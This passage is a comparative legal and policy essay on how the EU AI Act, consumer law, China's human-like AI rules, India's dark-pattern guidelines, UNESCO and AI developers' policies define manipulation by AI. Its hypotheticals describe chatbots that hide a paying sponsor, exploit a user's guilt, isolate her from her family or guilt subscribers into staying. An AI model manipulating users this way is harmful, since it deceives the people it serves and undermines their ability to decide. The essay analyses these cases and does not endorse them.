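One objection is that this definition covers almost everything, since hardly anyone knows how an advertisement influences them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems, such as those that compress video, don't influence decisions at all. They add that a technique has to produce its effects predictably, and that the Act forbids only techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause harm. These replies show that the ban wouldn't be too broad, but not that the definition picks out subliminal techniques, because it is mostly the other conditions that limit what the ban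 covers.

The European Parliament's amendments instead added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the word "subliminal" no longer had to cover everything. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless describe subliminal techniques much as the broad definition does, as influence whose existence, workings or effects the person is unaware of. Most of their examples, though, are narrow, such as images that flash by too quickly to see.

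The broad definition depends more on local knowledge than the narrow one. A sound that is too quiet for most people to hear in Lisbon is also too quiet for most people in Lagos. But if schools in just one of these cities teach children how apps personalise their messages, the same message could be subliminal only in the other city. An investigator could check this with a survey, without deciding whether the message was fair.

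### The average consumer

EU consumer law has dealt with cultural differences for decades. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive judges a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, "considering social, cultural and linguistic factors". The AI Act is meant to complement this directive, so the Commission recommends a similar test for Article 5(1)(a), based on the average member of the group a system targets.

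In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice considered cultural factors in a case about a firming cream that the cosmetics company Lancaster sold with "lifting" in its name. Its competitor Estée Lauder argued that German buyers would expect results as lasting as those of a surgical facelift. The court doubted that the average consumer would expect this, but left the German court to check whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave the word a different meaning in Germany. The same rule applied throughout the EU, but how it applied in this case depended on what German consumers understood by "lifting".

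This part of the test works well because a survey could show what buyers think the word means. But judges decide how careful a "reasonably" observant consumer ought to be, and a judge who thinks adults should see through flattery will protect fewer people than one who doesn't. The Commission stresses that the test isn't statistical, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of people fell for the trick. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions, which makes the standard somewhat more realistic.

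An average is also a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot that adapts to each user. Suppose most young women in a town can resist an appeal to family guilt, but a chatbot is designed to find and exploit the few who can't. The average user is still safe. The Commission allows for this by letting authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. That also reduces the risk of assuming that everyone in a country reacts alike.

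Another advantage of consumer law is that it does not require significant harm. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year. The act is supposed to address dark patterns and addictive design, and it could cover many small manipulations that Article 5 does not prohibit.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in a continuing emotional interaction with the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering and work assistants among the exclusions.

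Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* (2026) identifies Article 8 as the main list of prohibited content. According to the World Internet Conference's summary (2026), the Measures ban both content that "induces emotional dependency that could distort real-life social relationships" and "emotional manipulation to induce users to make irrational decisions".

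Translation affects how strict this last rule seems. In its summary of the earlier draft, Mayer Brown (2026) calls the decisions "unreasonable" instead of "irrational". "Irrational" might mean that a decision conflicts with the user's own aims, while "unreasonable" might mean only that officials or relatives disapprove of it. The Chinese phrase in the draft, *bu heli* (不合理), allows both readings.

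The ban on distorting relationships protects relationships themselves, which Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't mention. The EU's guidelines do consider relationships, such as by warning that a human-like system could stunt a child's social development, but they treat this as harm to the child. The Chinese Measures list national security and the public interest among their aims, alongside citizens' rights. They also forbid providers from offering minors virtual relatives or partners. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft also banned services from simulating the relatives of elderly users.

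Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence", 2026) contrasts the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin thinks the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. In Xin's view, China recognises that users are vulnerable and protects their social relationships by building values into the technology. This contrast fits the texts fairly well, but it doesn't show that the two peoples disagree. Californians who worry about lonely teenagers may prefer the Chinese rule, and the Chinese draft caused heated debate.

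Chinese scholars also disagree about the final version. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services"), think the final version needs better definitions of its concepts and uses too simple a criterion for deciding who is vulnerable. They would also consider users' mental condition. European critics of the AI Act have a similar complaint, and *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* calls for more precise definitions in the Act.

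China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they let users switch off personalised recommendations. But the word for manipulation, *caozong*, which can also mean rigging a market, appears in a ban on rigging rankings and search results to influence public opinion. Manipulation in this sense means distorting the information that everyone sees, which may or may not affect anyone's ability to decide.

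### India's list and UNESCO's recommendation

India's *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns* (2023) combine a general definition with a list of 13 practices. One of these, "confirm shaming", means creating a sense of "fear or shame or ridicule or guilt" to get a user to buy something or continue a subscription. An official can apply this definition without deciding whether the guilt is justified, because the rule covers only commercial pressure and few people think they have a duty to renew a subscription.

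UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has the widest backing, with all 193 member states adopting it in 2021. It recommends that governments pay special attention to the possibility of using AI to manipulate and abuse people's cognitive biases, but it doesn't define manipulation and isn't binding, which probably helps explain its wide support. It also describes every human being as belonging to a greater whole, an idea that Gyekye and Fan could both accept.

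| Text | Conduct | Mental element | Harm required | Who or what it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair an informed decision | Objective or effect; no intent needed | Significant | Individuals and groups |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Objective or effect; no intent needed | Significant | Vulnerable people and others harmed through them |
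| China, human-like AI (2026) | Emotional manipulation; inducing dependency | Inducing the user; no separate intent to harm | Irrational decisions or distorted relationships | Users, their relationships and public order |
| China, recommendation algorithms (2022) | Addictive design; rigging rankings and search results | Design of the algorithm, or use of it to sway opinion | Addiction, overspending or distorted public opinion | Users and public order |
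| India, dark patterns (2023) | Interfaces that mislead or pressure buyers | Design; for confirm shaming, mainly commercial gain | Impaired choice or breach of consumer rights | Consumers |
| UNESCO (2021) | Using AI to abuse cognitive biases | Not specified | Not specified | Everyone, especially children and older people |

### The daughter and the companion app

The EU's ban probably doesn't cover the open service that helped the woman think about her family. The Commission allows persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is transparent and accurate and leaves people able to judge for themselves. If her parents really would be hurt, the service gave her relevant information.

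The secret employer is more likely to have broken the law. Its chatbot concealed who was paying for the advice, which she needed to know to make an informed decision, and used her guilt to get her to stay. If she would otherwise have left, the only remaining question is whether staying caused her significant harm. An authority might find that it did if the job abroad paid three times as much and she had no chance of another. It might not if she could apply again next year, because the Commission considers reversible harm less serious. If she is glad to be near her parents, an authority that found significant harm would be deciding that she had suffered a harm she doesn't recognise.

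China's Measures wouldn't apply to a tool that only answers questions. If the employer instead ran an AI companion that the woman talked to every evening, officials would have to decide whether staying near her parents was an irrational decision. They might well think it wasn't, because Chinese law has required family members who live apart from elderly relatives to visit or contact them often since 2013.

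Now suppose a foreign recruiter runs the companion. Every evening it tells her that her parents are holding her back, until she leaves and stops calling them. The technique is much the same as the employer's, but it pushes her in the opposite direction. In China, the recruiter's companion looks riskier than the employer's because it may have distorted her relationship with her parents. In the EU, the same four conditions apply to both companies, though an authority could also count serious psychological harm to the parents.

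India's guidelines don't help her in either case, because she isn't buying anything. They do fit a companion app that tells subscribers it will be heartbroken if they cancel. Officials could treat this as confirm shaming even if a subscriber loses only the price of another month. Article 5 of the AI Act wouldn't cover so small a loss, but European consumer law might.

A researcher who counted violations of these laws would therefore get three different results from the same transcripts. Much of the difference would come from each law's purpose, so it would be weak evidence of how Indians, Chinese and Europeans use the word "manipulation".

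### What AI developers forbid

AI developers also write definitions of manipulation and apply them to users in many countries. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that made thousands of daughters feel guilty might never reach it. The company uses the threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, not to judge whether a particular conversation is manipulative.

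The company also has to choose which contexts are high-stakes. Akbulut and colleagues tested public policy, finance and health, which matter almost everywhere. People in a society where families arrange marriages might want to add marriage, since bad advice about it can affect two families for decades.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Including persuasion makes more sense as a warning about scale than as part of a definition meant to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. A model that could persuade millions of people might be dangerous even if each argument seemed fair. But researchers can't use this description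 to separate manipulative conversations from honest ones.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, comes closer to a rule for conversations. It says a model should not pursue its own agenda by steering users, including by psychologically manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. Concealment is fairly easy to check in any country. But the secret employer's agenda isn't the model's own, so that passage alone might not cover it.

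In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages its models from isolating users or making them emotionally reliant. This resembles the Chinese ban on emotional dependency that distorts real-life relationships. An American company and Chinese regulators could therefore both object to a chatbot that tells a lonely man he doesn't need his friends. The company might be concerned with his well-being, and the regulators with both his well-being and social order. They might disagree about a chatbot that helps a woman leave a controlling family.

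### One standard or several

Under a single worldwide standard, developers would know in advance what they may build, and a user who moved from Manila to Madrid would keep the same protection. The standard would also protect people who disagree with the majority in their country. Suppose that 80% of people in a country think daughters should stay near their parents, and the law treats any appeal to that duty as fair. That law would not protect the daughters of the other 20% from an employer that exploited their guilt. A worldwide rule against hidden sponsors would protect them whatever the majority believed.

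One argument for local standards is that people should have a say in the rules that apply to them. Indonesians did not elect the people who write policies at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a company that treated every mention of family duty as manipulation would impose its own view of family life on millions of users. Local officials are also more likely to know what people in their country understand and which tricks are common there. The average-consumer test shows that a single rule can allow for this local knowledge.

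Legitimacy is a weaker argument where citizens can't vote out the government or criticise it, and "manipulation" could easily become a ground for censorship there. China's draft rules placed emotional manipulation and inducing unreasonable decisions in the same article as general content bans. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), those bans covered content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities. If a chatbot accurately described a banned religious group and a user decided to join it, an official could say that the chatbot had induced an unreasonable decision, even though it had only given the user information.

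Democracies face this risk too. A minister who lost a referendum could claim that chatbots had distorted voters' beliefs, and a definition that includes persuasion would make the claim easier to defend. Requiring proof of a specific technique, as Article 5 of the AI Act does, would help. It would also help to ask whether officials would object to the same technique if it supported the opposite conclusion. A rule that sponsors must identify themselves applies equally to the employer who wants the woman to stay and the recruiter who wants her to go. If officials punish only the recruiter, they are probably protecting a view about daughters rather than the woman's ability to decide.

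This test won't stop a government from enforcing a neutral rule selectively, for example by investigating only the sponsors it dislikes. Independent courts and published decisions would make that harder. Companies with worldwide policies can avoid some of this pressure, but only until a government requires them to follow local rules to do business in its country.
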